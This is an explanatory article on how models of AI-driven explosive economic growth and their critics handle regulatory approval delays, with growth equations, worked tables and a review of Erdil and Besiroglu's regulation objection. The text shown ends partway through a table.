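# How models of AI-driven explosive growth, and their critics, treat regulatory delay

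## What explosive growth and approval constraints are

In the economics of artificial intelligence, explosive growth means that world output grows by at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. In some economic models, growth reaches that rate once AI can do most of the work that people now do. Critics reply that many goods cannot be used until someone approves them. Regulators must license new drugs and certify new aircraft and reactors, cities must issue building permits, and people do much of that work at human speed. An approval constraint is any rule that requires permission before a product, process or use can add to output. The dispute is over how much such rules would slow an economy that AI could otherwise speed up.

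Estimates of AI's effect on growth alone vary widely. In *Artificial intelligence*, a literature review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin (2026) found estimates ranging from small productivity gains over the next decade to explosive growth in scenarios where AI automates both production and research.

### The 30% threshold

The threshold follows *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Ten years of 3% growth would increase world output by about a third, while ten years at 30% would multiply it almost fourteenfold.

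Davidson illustrates this with the electrification of British and American factories and homes, which took from about 1880 to 1950. At ten times the pace, it would have taken seven years.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a slightly stricter definition, under which world output in a given year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes growth that only recovers lost output. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and output rose to 90 the next year, that year's growth would be 50%, but it would not count because output would still be below its pre-disaster level.

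The same arithmetic shows why approval times matter to the argument. If a drug takes five years to go from application to approval, an economy growing at 3% a year will be 16% larger at approval than at application, and one growing at 30% a year will be 3.7 times as large.

### Workers that investment can multiply

Davidson uses laptops to explain the case for faster growth. If a billion good laptops went to the workers who would gain most from them, output would rise. Another billion would raise it by less. Once ten billion were in circulation, the next billion would add almost nothing, because each laptop needs a user and the supply of people is limited. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it is one reason a country cannot grow quickly forever just by buying more equipment.

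If factories could also produce AI systems able to do anything a person can do with a laptop, the shortage of users would disappear. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this change as labour becoming "accumulable", meaning that society can enlarge the stock of workers by reinvesting output, as it already does with machines. More machines and AI workers would produce more wealth, some of which would pay for still more of both. Human population no longer responds to investment in this way. According to Davidson, for most of history better ideas fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up. That loop broke around 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as they grew wealthier.

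AI could restart accelerating growth through research. In a semi-endogenous growth model, research raises productivity but ideas get harder to find, so lasting growth needs ever more research input. Population limits that input while researchers are human, but if AI systems do the research, the limit depends on how many of them society can afford to build and run.

All of this depends on a strong assumption, which in Davidson's version is that AI will be able to replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, founding companies and running factories. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks may slow growth in the rest of the economy.

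### Tasks, substitution and the Baumol effect

To handle that possibility, economists divide production into tasks and then specify how well one task can stand in for another. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, σ is the percentage by which firms raise their use of the cheaper task relative to the dearer one. At σ = 0 they use the two in fixed proportions whatever the prices. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an unlimited supply of one leaves total output finite. (Some papers use ρ = (σ − 1)/σ instead, which is negative when σ is below 1.)

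A small example shows how much depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. A firm makes its product through two tasks, design and testing, and spends half its budget on each. AI then makes design a thousand times cheaper, while testing costs the same as before. If σ is constant, the cost of one unit of the product falls from 1 to (½ × 0.001^(1−σ) + ½)^(1/(1−σ)), or to the square root of 0.001 when σ is exactly 1. The table shows the resulting output.

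| σ | Output from the same budget | Output if design were free | Share of budget going to testing, after the price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 times as much | 2 times | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 times | 4 times | 97% |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 500 times | no limit | 0.1% |

With σ at 0.5, a thousandfold improvement in half of the work less than quadruples output. Testing then takes nearly the whole budget, and another thousandfold improvement in design would add only about 6%. After that, the firm can grow only as fast as testing improves or its budget grows. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones expand. Farming is the standard example. Aghion, Jones and Jones brought the idea into the study of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic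 Growth*, writing that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Such a task is called a weak link. Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe the extreme case in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. If σ is below 1 and every task but one is in infinite supply, output equals the output of the remaining task.

Computers offer a rough real-world check. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones as saying that a desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States. Modellers often use this range for substitution between tasks, which is a different quantity, because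 they lack a better estimate.

The example works the same way whether testing is slow because it is hard to automate or because the law requires a three-year trial for something AI could test in an afternoon. An approval constraint can therefore create a weak link where technology alone would not. The approval-bound sector is the part of the economy whose output such requirements hold back, and its weight in the total depends on the same σ.

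### Rules on AI and rules on products

Approval constraints fall into two easily confused groups. Rules on AI limit the training of AI systems or bar them from certain work. Rules on products set conditions for drugs, aircraft, reactors, buildings and other goods, whether a person or an AI designed them.

In August 2025, Illinois prohibited anyone from using AI to make therapeutic decisions, according to *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a release from IDFPR, the state's professional licensing department. Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative and support work. However good the software becomes, a person has to make the therapeutic decisions, so the number of therapists limits how many patients can get treatment.

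Drug approval in the United States applies to products, so a company can freely use AI to search for molecules, but any drug it finds still has to go through approval. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes a significant rise in drug applications that use AI at some stage, and commits the agency's drug centre to ensuring that drugs are safe and effective. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI, which covers AI-generated evidence about safety, effectiveness and quality. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the guidance does not cover using AI to discover drugs.

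The two kinds of rule limit growth at different points. The Illinois act keeps AI workers out of a task, so investment cannot multiply the labour that does it. Drug approval allows the number of AI workers and candidate drugs to explode, but a candidate treats nobody until the agency approves it. Governments would also have to write most of the rules on AI that economists discuss, whereas drug, aircraft and building approval have been in force for decades and would apply to AI-designed goods with no new law.

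Some cases fall between rules on products and rules on AI. For example, software that reads medical scans may need approval as a medical device. This is formally a rule on a product, but it has the economic effect of a rule on AI, because radiologists keep reading the scans while the application is pending.

### Fixed delays and capacity limits

Approval can also cause delays in two ways. A fixed delay is a time between application and approval that does not depend on the number of applications. A drug trial that must follow patients for three years takes three years however many companies are running trials. A capacity limit is the most an agency can approve in a year, determined for example by its number of examiners. Applications beyond that limit wait in a queue.

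At today's growth rates, a fixed approval delay and a cap on yearly approvals can look much alike, since both can cause years of waiting. Under explosive growth, their effects differ. Suppose AI raises the number of new designs by 30% a year and has been doing so for some time, with 100 designs arriving in year 0. One agency takes exactly five years to decide on each design. Another decides immediately but can handle only 100 designs a year.

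| Year | New designs | Approvals with a five-year delay | Approvals with a limit of 100 a year | Queue under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 27 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 371 | 100 | 100 | 676 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 371 | 100 | 4,541 |
| 15 | 5,119 | 1,379 | 100 | 20,247 |

Under the fixed delay, approvals also grow by 30% a year, but five years late. Every year, they equal 27% of that year's new designs. Economists would call the reduction in approvals a level effect, a one-time change in the size of something, as opposed to a growth effect, a lasting change in its rate of growth. The level effect is large here because designs grow so quickly. If they grew by only 3% a year, the same delay would leave approvals at 86% of new designs.

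Under the capacity limit, the queue grows while the number of designs approved each year stays the same. A design that joins the queue at the end of year 10 waits about 45 years.

The example makes three simplifications that matter later. It takes the 30% growth rate as given, but in a full growth model approved products help pay for the next round of machines and AI workers, so a delay may slow the loop itself. It also holds the ceiling at 100, but an agency whose staff grows by 3% a year will approve 3% more each year, and the ceiling might grow much faster at an agency that can safely hand part of the review to AI. Finally, the table counts designs without considering their value. An agency that picked the best 100 out of 5,119 would probably add more to output than one that took the first 100 in line.

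Most real approval systems impose both a minimum delay and a limit on volume, because trials and inspections take time and assessors can handle only so many.

### How a constraint can enter a model

A growth model is a set of equations, so a rule affects the model only if it changes one of them. It can do this in five main ways.

- **A lag.** Output this year depends on designs or investment from some years ago. This is the natural way to write a fixed delay. Erdil and Besiroglu include a lag of this type, though theirs is on investment in AI workers and capital, with no regulator involved.
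- **A ceiling.** Some quantity cannot rise above a set amount. An agency's yearly capacity fits here, and so does a limit on the size of AI training runs, which users can switch on in the model that Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, built at the research group Epoch AI.
- **A ban on automating a task.** The task stays with human workers however capable AI becomes, as in the Illinois act. With σ below 1, even a narrow ban can matter a great deal in the long run, because the banned task turns into a weak link.
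- **An added cost.** The activity stays legal and becomes more expensive. A tax on AI use or on computer chips has this form. So does an adjustment cost, an extra cost of expanding a stock of capital quickly, which may stand in for permits along with ordinary bottlenecks such as scarce builders. Costs slow growth less abruptly than ceilings do, since a firm with enough to gain can pay them.
- **Nothing at all.** The equations from which Erdil and Besiroglu derive explosive growth contain capital, workers, productivity and investment, and no approval step. They discuss regulation separately, in words. In equations of this kind a new product adds to output as soon as the labour and capital to make it exist, and anyone who expects approval to take time has to adjust the resulting growth rate by some argument from outside the model.

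## Semi-endogenous growth models and the effect of a fixed delay

The main argument for explosive growth rests on two equations, one for production and one for research. Erdil and Besiroglu write production as

Y = A × K^β

Y is output, A is productivity (roughly, the state of technology), and K is the stock of all inputs that investment can increase. Once AI can replace human labour, K includes AI workers as well as machines and buildings. The exponent β gives the returns to scale. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output, and if β is 0.5, it raises output by 41%.

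The research equation is

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is investment in research and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when society spends more on research at one time. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When φ is positive, each further 1% of productivity takes more research than the last.

### When growth accelerates

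Suppose output grows by 10% a year and fixed shares of it go to research and to new capital. Research investment and capital then also grow by 10% a year. Productivity, A, can grow steadily only if the extra research investment exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which happens when A grows at λ/φ times 10%. Capital growth adds β times 10% to output growth, so output grows at (λ/φ + β) × 10% in total.

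If λ/φ + β is 1.2, investment growth of 10% leads to output growth of 12%. Investment growth then rises to 12%, which leads to output growth of 14.4%, and so on without limit. If the sum is 0.8, growth falls from 10% to 8% to 6.4%. Growth holds steady only if the sum is exactly 1.

When the sum exceeds 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with the level of output. Output then becomes infinite at a finite date, because each doubling takes less time than the one before it. If the first doubling takes 10 years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it, infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years. Nobody expects infinite output, so the result means that growth would accelerate until something outside the equations stopped it.

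Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ in the United States, from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom and colleagues (2020). At that value, each doubling of research investment eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Growth then accelerates if β is above 0.68, that is, if doubling all the machines and AI workers raises output by more than 60%.

That threshold is low. According to the replication argument, an economy that doubled all its physical inputs could at least do everything twice, which would make β equal to 1. Land and some natural resources are hard to double, so the true figure may be lower. Erdil and Besiroglu still think it is probably well above 0.68, though they concede that the acceleration might stop before growth reaches 30%.

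The same numbers explain why growth is not accelerating today. Without AI workers, K covers only ordinary capital, for which Erdil and Besiroglu elsewhere use an exponent of 0.3, so the sum is 0.62. With that sum, growth lasts only as long as the number of researchers keeps rising.

Neither equation includes an approval step, so any discovery, whether a drug or a better way to schedule deliveries, immediately raises A, which multiplies all output. Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation separately and judge it unlikely to block explosive growth.

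### What Davidson's models assume

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy gives semi-endogenous models about a 75% chance of correctly explaining the steady growth since 1900. In most rival models, growth is steady only if some parameter has an exact value, like the sum of 1 above, and there is usually no reason why it should.

The report also looks at a much longer record, in which world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. In a simple curve fitted to data going back to 10,000 BCE, output approaches infinity by 2047. Davidson lists such implications among the objections to these models and concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".

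No step in the report's feedback loop between ideas, output and AI systems has to wait for regulatory approval. Erdil and Besiroglu write that Ben Jones and Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the report, raised regulation as a possible constraint on growth.

Two years later, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) modeled the transition in more detail. It estimated the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. In the model, better software, better chips and more spending allow larger training runs, which let AI do more tasks, including the research that improves software and chips. The transition took a median of about three years across 10,000 simulations, and less than ten months in a tenth of them.

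Davidson states that the model assumes no lag between developing an AI system and deploying it. The definitions account for part of this lag, because AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within one year, provided they made it a priority. This describes how fast firms could move if nothing stopped them, so it excludes time spent waiting for a regulator. The model does include one physical delay, between designing better chips and producing them, because manufacturers may have to upgrade or build factories.

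The model leaves out deployment lags, which matters most for its output figures. Two years before AI can automate every cognitive task, the median doubling time of world output is 2.4 years, or growth of about 33% a year. A year later, the doubling time is 0.7 years. In a footnote, Davidson writes that the missing lags strongly suggest these growth rates are too high.

Davidson is less worried about the estimate of how fast AI improves. AI research and chip production are not customer-facing, so Davidson expects them to meet fewer regulations and less resistance from people who distrust AI. Even so, Davidson's forecast lengthens the transition by about 30% to allow for lags in using AI for research, in moving workers to new tasks and in other work that the model omits. Davidson chose this adjustment by judgement, outside the model's equations, and it excludes any unusually large effort to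 slow AI down for safety. Davidson also suggests that AI well above human level might shorten deployment delays by speeding up the processes that cause them.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the semi-endogenous model to several research sectors that help one another. Better software, for instance, can speed up research on chips, which then speeds up research on software. They call this the technological feedback loop. In a second, economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years.

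Approval time does not enter that condition. The slides for an earlier version of the work, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), open with a quotation that touches on regulation. According to the quotation, regulation could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but automating AI research would be enough anyway, since the automated researchers could then solve the remaining problems.

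However, a solution to a problem may still need approval before it can be used. The argument works best for the technological loop, which can run largely inside AI companies. The economic loop needs actual output, some of which must be approved first.

### A delay outside the reinvestment loop

The effect of a fixed delay on growth depends on whether the delayed product helps to make more products. In an economy where AI does nearly all the work, a drug for a disease of old age may be very valuable to patients, but it does not help anyone build factories or AI systems. (Some revenue from the drug may fund new investment, but this effect is small and is ignored here.) If approval takes five years, patients get this drug and every later one five years late.

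The delay therefore has only a level effect. In the earlier example of an agency that spends five years on each design, if growth is accelerating, it continues to accelerate, but the sector reaches each growth rate five years later.

### A delay inside the loop

Permits for power stations, chip factories and data centres are different, because these facilities produce what is needed to build more of them. The effect is easiest to see without technological progress, which Erdil and Besiroglu leave out of a second model. In that model, output depends on machines and workers, most of the workers are AI systems, and doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Output then grows at a steady rate that depends on how much society saves and how much an AI worker costs.

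They estimate that computing hardware able to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker, not counting robots. At that price, saving 20% of output is enough for growth of 30% a year. If a brain takes ten times as much computation, which is at the high end of the estimates they cite, society would have to save its entire output.

Write K for the combined stock of machines and AI workers. Without a delay,

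dK/dt = a × K(t)

so the stock grows at the rate a. Now suppose every addition to the stock has to wait d years for approval. What enters service today depends on what the economy could afford d years ago:

dK/dt = a × K(t − d)

If growth settles at a rate g, the stock d years ago was e^(−gd) times its present size. Dividing both sides by K(t) gives

g = a × e^(−gd)

Take a = 30% and a delay of five years. The solution is g = 14.5%. At that rate, the stock five years ago was 48% of what it is today, so additions are 48% of what they would be without the delay, and 48% of 30% is 14.5%. With a one-year delay growth is about 24%, and with ten years it is 10.5%. (These rates compound continuously. The threshold for explosive growth, 30% over a full year, is about 26% on this scale, so even a one-year delay is enough to bring this economy below it.)

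Better or cheaper AI does little to make up for a long delay. If undelayed growth were 100% instead of 30%, growth with a ten-year delay would rise only from 10.5% to about 17.5%. How much enters service now depends on the size of the economy ten years ago, and faster growth makes that economy smaller relative to today's. With a ten-year delay, growth would reach the explosive threshold only if undelayed growth were more than 360% a year.

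This is a stylised derivation, not a forecast. It assumes that the delay is the same for all capital, that saving never changes, and that AI does not shorten the delay. Economists call this kind of delay "time to build". If half of all investment could avoid the five-year delay and the two kinds of capital were interchangeable, growth would be about 20% instead of 14.5%. Investors would also move their money towards whatever needed no permit. If the approval-free half were useless without the other half, as data centres are without electricity, avoiding the delay would help much less.

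### Erdil and Besiroglu's smoothed lag

Erdil and Besiroglu test their second model against investment delays in an appendix. They do not use a fixed wait. Instead, realised investment I gradually catches up with the amount that society sets aside:

dK/dt = I

dI/dt = η × (sY − I)

Here s is the share of output saved, and η is the speed of adjustment. This makes realised investment a moving average of past saving, in which recent years count most. The average lag is 1/η years. Writing a again for growth without any lag, the growth rate is

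g = (η/2) × (√(1 + 4a/η) − 1)

If η equals a, growth falls to 0.618 times its undelayed rate. Erdil and Besiroglu think that the average lag is probably a few years and that a reduction of this size is small compared with the uncertainty about saving rates and the productivity of capital. They conclude that it can be safely ignored.

That seems right if the question is whether growth would be several times faster than today. It is less convincing for the 30% threshold, because an economy otherwise headed for 30% growth would grow at 18.5%. They also say that lags matter little unless the lags are much longer than 18 months, a figure that assumes yearly output equal to two-thirds of the capital stock. Their own cost estimates imply output of about 1.5 times the stock, since otherwise saving 20% of output could not produce 30% growth. Using that ratio reduces the 18 months to about eight.

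The table compares the two kinds of lag.

| Growth without a lag | Average lag | Growth with a fixed delay | Growth with a smoothed lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 year | 23.7% | 24.2% |
| 30% | 5 years | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| 30% | 10 years | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| 100% | 1 year | 56.7% | 61.8% |
| 100% | 5 years | 26.5% | 35.8% |
| 100% | 10 years | 17.5% | 27.0% |

A smoothed lag slows growth less than a fixed delay because some investment arrives early. With an average lag of five years, 18% of the money set aside today becomes productive capital within a year, and half does within three and a half years. That early capital starts producing more capital while the rest is still delayed. Some investment takes more than ten years to arrive, but in a fast-growing economy the gain from the early arrivals outweighs the loss from the late ones.

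The smoothed lag divides a by 1 + g/η, while the fixed delay divides it by e^(gd). For the same average lag, the second divisor is always larger, and the gap widens as growth speeds up. Reaching the explosive threshold would take undelayed growth of 95% with a smoothed lag averaging ten years, and more than 360% with a fixed delay of ten years.

A smoothed lag is a reasonable description of construction, where some projects finish quickly and others take much longer, but it fits a legal minimum delay badly. If a rule requires three years of testing, nothing arrives in the first year, so the appendix understates the effect of the delay.

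Erdil and Besiroglu also approach the problem from historical experience. They argue that slow-building capital would prevent explosive growth only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the wider economy grew. China sustained growth of about 10% a year during its catch-up, with single years around 15%, so the 30% threshold would require doubling the best of those years, with AI to help. (Epoch AI's *GATE* model uses adjustment costs instead of a lag.)

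### Delays when growth is accelerating

A fixed delay on all investment, in research as well as capital, also prevents output from becoming infinite at a finite date, even with increasing returns (λ/φ + β > 1). If investment takes d years to have any effect, growth over the next d years depends only on investment already made. That investment is finite, so output is still finite at the end of the period. The same is true of every later period of d years.

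The growth rate can still keep rising under a fixed delay. In the earlier example, investment growth of 10% led to output growth of 12% and then 14.4%, and with a delay each of those rounds takes time. Once growth is very fast, the growth rate multiplies by roughly λ/φ + β every d years, and before that it rises more slowly. With λ/φ at 0.32 and β at 1, a five-year delay would let the growth rate rise by at most about a third every five years. This calculation is as stylised as the one for constant returns, but it shows that a fixed delay can rule out infinite output without capping the growth rate.

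The result holds only if the delay applies to every loop. If one loop is not delayed and is strong enough to accelerate without the others, the delay no longer rules out infinite output in the equations. Software research is the obvious candidate, since a company can usually test a new algorithm on its own computers without anyone's permission. Product rules would barely affect that loop, but rules on AI, such as limits on training runs, could slow it.

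### Research steps that cannot run in parallel

Software research has delays even without a regulator. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that standard models omit them. In the research equation above, enough investment can make productivity grow arbitrarily fast at any moment, even if λ is low. Trammell finds this implausible.

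Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. The factory will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join the team. Engineers have to identify possible improvements, implement them and test them, usually over several rounds. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once, but until they have one, adding engineers cannot eliminate the delay.

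AI research has similar limits. Parts of a training run have to wait for the results of earlier parts, so extra chips allow more experiments to run at once but don't make each one finish sooner. A million AI researchers also need to avoid repeating one another's work and to combine what they find. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets researchers divide up the work and combine the results. The amount of useful research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology.

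Whether automated research leads to an explosion depends on how fast that technology improves:

- If it keeps pace with the supply of research effort, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

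Trammell does not claim to know which case is true and says that researchers have barely studied the question. One proposed experiment would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and a fixed amount of time, to see when adding agents stops helping. Copies of an AI system can share code and results more easily than people can, so switching to AI researchers might bring a large one-time improvement, but Trammell argues that there would still be a limit.

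Trammell's account includes testing among the sequential steps, but not approval. A required trial would also count as one, since it has to finish before the next step can begin, and if a design needs approval in each of four rounds, the delays add up. Engineers can shorten some steps with better simulators or faster chips, but a three-year trial required by law can be shortened only by changing the law.

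Limits on parallel research would not stop every route to explosive growth. In the model with no technological progress, the economy grows by making more of the existing types of machines and AI workers. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing models of advanced AI, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if no research were automated, while automating research alone may not be enough. If growth came mainly from production, delays in approving power stations and factories would matter more than delays in approving new inventions.

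## Erdil and Besiroglu's review of the regulation objection

Regulation is the first of nine objections to explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu discuss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ben Garfinkel and the economist Ben Jones had all raised it in 2021. Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation of AI training and deployment would block explosive growth. Their reasons apply much better to rules on AI than to rules on products.

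### Three ways to restrict AI

Governments could restrict large training runs or make them more expensive. Developers have improved AI mainly by training larger models on more data, which takes so many chips that a large run is hard to hide. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could, for some time, enforce limits on runs above roughly 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps).

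Governments could also bar AI from certain work. Erdil and Besiroglu mention courtrooms and hospitals, where laws might allow AI only under adequate human supervision. The Illinois act on therapy is such a rule.

Finally, courts and legislatures could slow AI development through intellectual property law. If they apply it broadly, developers could lose access to much of their training data and struggle to earn money from their systems, so investors would put less into better AI.

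Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such rules may be prudent. They also think the objection has become more plausible over the past decade because AI now depends heavily on chips and data. Visible accidents could frighten governments into acting.

These are all rules on AI. The hospital example comes closest to a rule on products, but it restricts who may do the work rather than which products a hospital may use.

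### The size of the gains and rivalry between states

Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument is about incentives. AI that could replace human labour might increase output many times over, far more than any recent invention has. That would give governments strong reasons to allow it and companies strong reasons to get around a ban. AI also matters for national security, so Erdil and Besiroglu expect that any international agreement to slow it down would be imperfect.

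In an April 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil used this argument to explain why past experience might mislead people who expect regulation to hold AI back. They have seen it hold back housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, but Erdil thinks those technologies had far less to offer than AI.

However, the gains come from AI as a whole, while regulators approve one product at a time. A government can allow AI in every office and laboratory and still require trials for each drug. An official certifying an aircraft weighs its benefits against the risk of a crash, and AI's effect on world output doesn't make the aircraft safer. An economy full of AI workers would also need houses and power stations, which would still require permits.

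The best reply is that rivalry would probably weaken the approval rules that matter most for growth, those governing the reinvestment loop. A government in an arms race wants electricity and chips, so it might speed up permits for power stations and chip factories without changing its drug rules. The growth lost to the remaining rules would depend on the size of the sector they cover and how well other goods could substitute for its output.

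In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Erdil asked critics to name a sector, such as health care, and give its share of output and the elasticity of substitution. He also asked them to consider how many workers from automated jobs could move into it.

### Cheaper training

Limits on training runs get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates from computer vision of how quickly the computation needed for a given level of performance falls. One estimate is that it halves every 9 months, and the other is every 16 months. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years. At those rates, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take between 10^23 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP in ten years, and training it would cost 2,900 to 165,000 times less.

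Erdil and Besiroglu see no reason why the compute requirement should stop falling before it reaches the level of the human brain. They assume the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP a second, so thirty years of life comes to about 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the scale at which they think limits are enforceable. Enforcing a limit near 10^24 FLOP would require surveillance comparable to tracking every child born in the world.

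More recent figures also support the argument, but only indirectly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but this is the cost of using AI, not of training it.

Cheap training does little to undermine the other kinds of rule. An inspector can check whether a hospital employs enough doctors without finding a hidden data centre, and a company that designs a drug on a laptop still can't sell it legally without approval. Cheap AI does help people get around regulation of advice and software, since anyone can ask a chatbot for medical or legal advice at home, but it doesn't help them get around regulation of aircraft or reactors.

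### Nuclear weapons or nuclear power

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear energy regulation. Governments coordinate on nuclear weapons, but imperfectly, and the weapons have still spread. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the two cases differ because countries can replace nuclear power with coal, gas and hydroelectric dams at a similar cost, but have no comparable substitute for nuclear weapons.

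The comparison with weapons suits military AI better than it suits economic growth. A state builds weapons for its own use and needs no licence to sell them. AI can raise world output by a large factor only if ordinary firms use it openly, under the laws of the countries where they operate, so nuclear power is the closer parallel. Many AI-designed products would also have substitutes. When a regulator rejects a new drug, patients can usually still take the old one, so by Barnett and colleagues' test such products should be easy to hold back.

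A defender could answer that substitutes matter less as the gap in quality grows. A government loses little by refusing a slightly better drug, but it would find it much harder to withhold a cure for a disease that has no other treatment.

### England's ban on exporting machines

Few technologies have ever multiplied output tenfold, so there is little historical evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu use the example of Industrial Revolution machinery, which England tried to keep to itself by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Drawing on the historian David Jeremy, they describe how smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s, until the government gave up and repealed the bans. They know of no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay such a technology.

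Barnett and colleagues also cite Catholic monarchies' attempts to control the printing press and 1990s American restrictions on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years.

The English case shows that governments struggle to stop know-how from crossing borders. It is weak evidence about approval at home, because no domestic safety rule gave way. England wanted its own factories to use the machines and was trying to keep them from foreigners.

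The Industrial Revolution is also a poor test of how much a delay matters. Clancy (2026) notes in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* that growth in British income per person rose from about 0.07% a year before 1652 to about 1% by 1850. In an acceleration that slow, a ten-year delay to one technology would barely show, but it would matter far more at 30% growth. Clancy also doubts that the Industrial Revolution is a good precedent for a tenfold acceleration today, partly because single years of growth at ten times the long-run average were fairly common when it began and are much rarer now.

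Companies that can't get a permit in one country may build in another, which could still put pressure on approval rules. Erdil said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that growth would probably differ by jurisdiction, with the more permissive ones ahead. This might take a long time to show up in world output. Suppose a country with 1% of the world economy removes every approval rule and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. Its economy would take about 20 years to match the rest of the world's, and even then world growth would be only 16.5%. Faster growth in that country, or quick imitation elsewhere, would shorten this time.

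### Delay and the overall odds

Erdil and Besiroglu concede that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, but they doubt it could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades.

A rule that stretches out the transition is more likely to keep growth below the 30% threshold than one that only postpones it. Growth can still explode after a 20-year ban on advanced AI ends, but it may never reach 30% if governments let AI into the economy a little at a time. Discussing slow automation, the review gives the example of a 10,000-fold increase in output spread evenly over 80 years, which is 12% growth a year. To average 30%, the same increase would have to happen within 35 years. A limit on approval capacity is more likely to stretch out the transition than a fixed approval delay outside the reinvestment loop, which mostly postpones it.

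The review rates five of its nine objections "unlikely" (10% to 33%) to block explosive growth and the other four "very unlikely" (1% to 10%). If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against combining the ratings this way, because the objections tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if AI workers are less valuable than the models predict, governments give up less by restricting them. Regulation is therefore most likely to be strict where growth would have been slower anyway.

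Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", meaning 33% to 66%, if AI able to do most or all economic tasks arrives by 2100. They call estimates below 20% unreasonably low. Their introduction also gives about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth both happen by 2100. These estimates are consistent only if they think such AI is quite likely to arrive. Even if the chance of explosive growth given such AI is 66%, the top of their range, the chance of the AI arriving would have to be about three in four.

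Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, puts the odds of explosive growth at "perhaps slightly better than even" and lists regulation among the strongest objections. Many economists are more sceptical about the near future. Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, but they make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

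### When some tasks stay manual

Even a permanent ban on automating some work could leave room for a large rise in output. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a model in which output depends on many tasks of equal weight, and the economy divides a fixed supply of inputs, such as workers, among them. AI then does an unlimited amount of every task except a fraction f. They assume that σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative. If all the existing inputs move to those tasks, output rises by a factor of

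f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5), this is 0.1^(−2), a 100-fold increase. It combines two tenfold gains:

- The unlimited supply of automated tasks raises output by f^(1/ρ), or 10 times, even if nobody changes jobs.
- The 90% of workers whose tasks AI took over then join the other 10%. Each remaining task gets ten times as many workers, which multiplies output by another 1/f.

The second gain disappears if inputs can't move. The table shows how much difference this makes.

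| Tasks left to people (f) | σ | ρ | Output if inputs can move | Output if they cannot |
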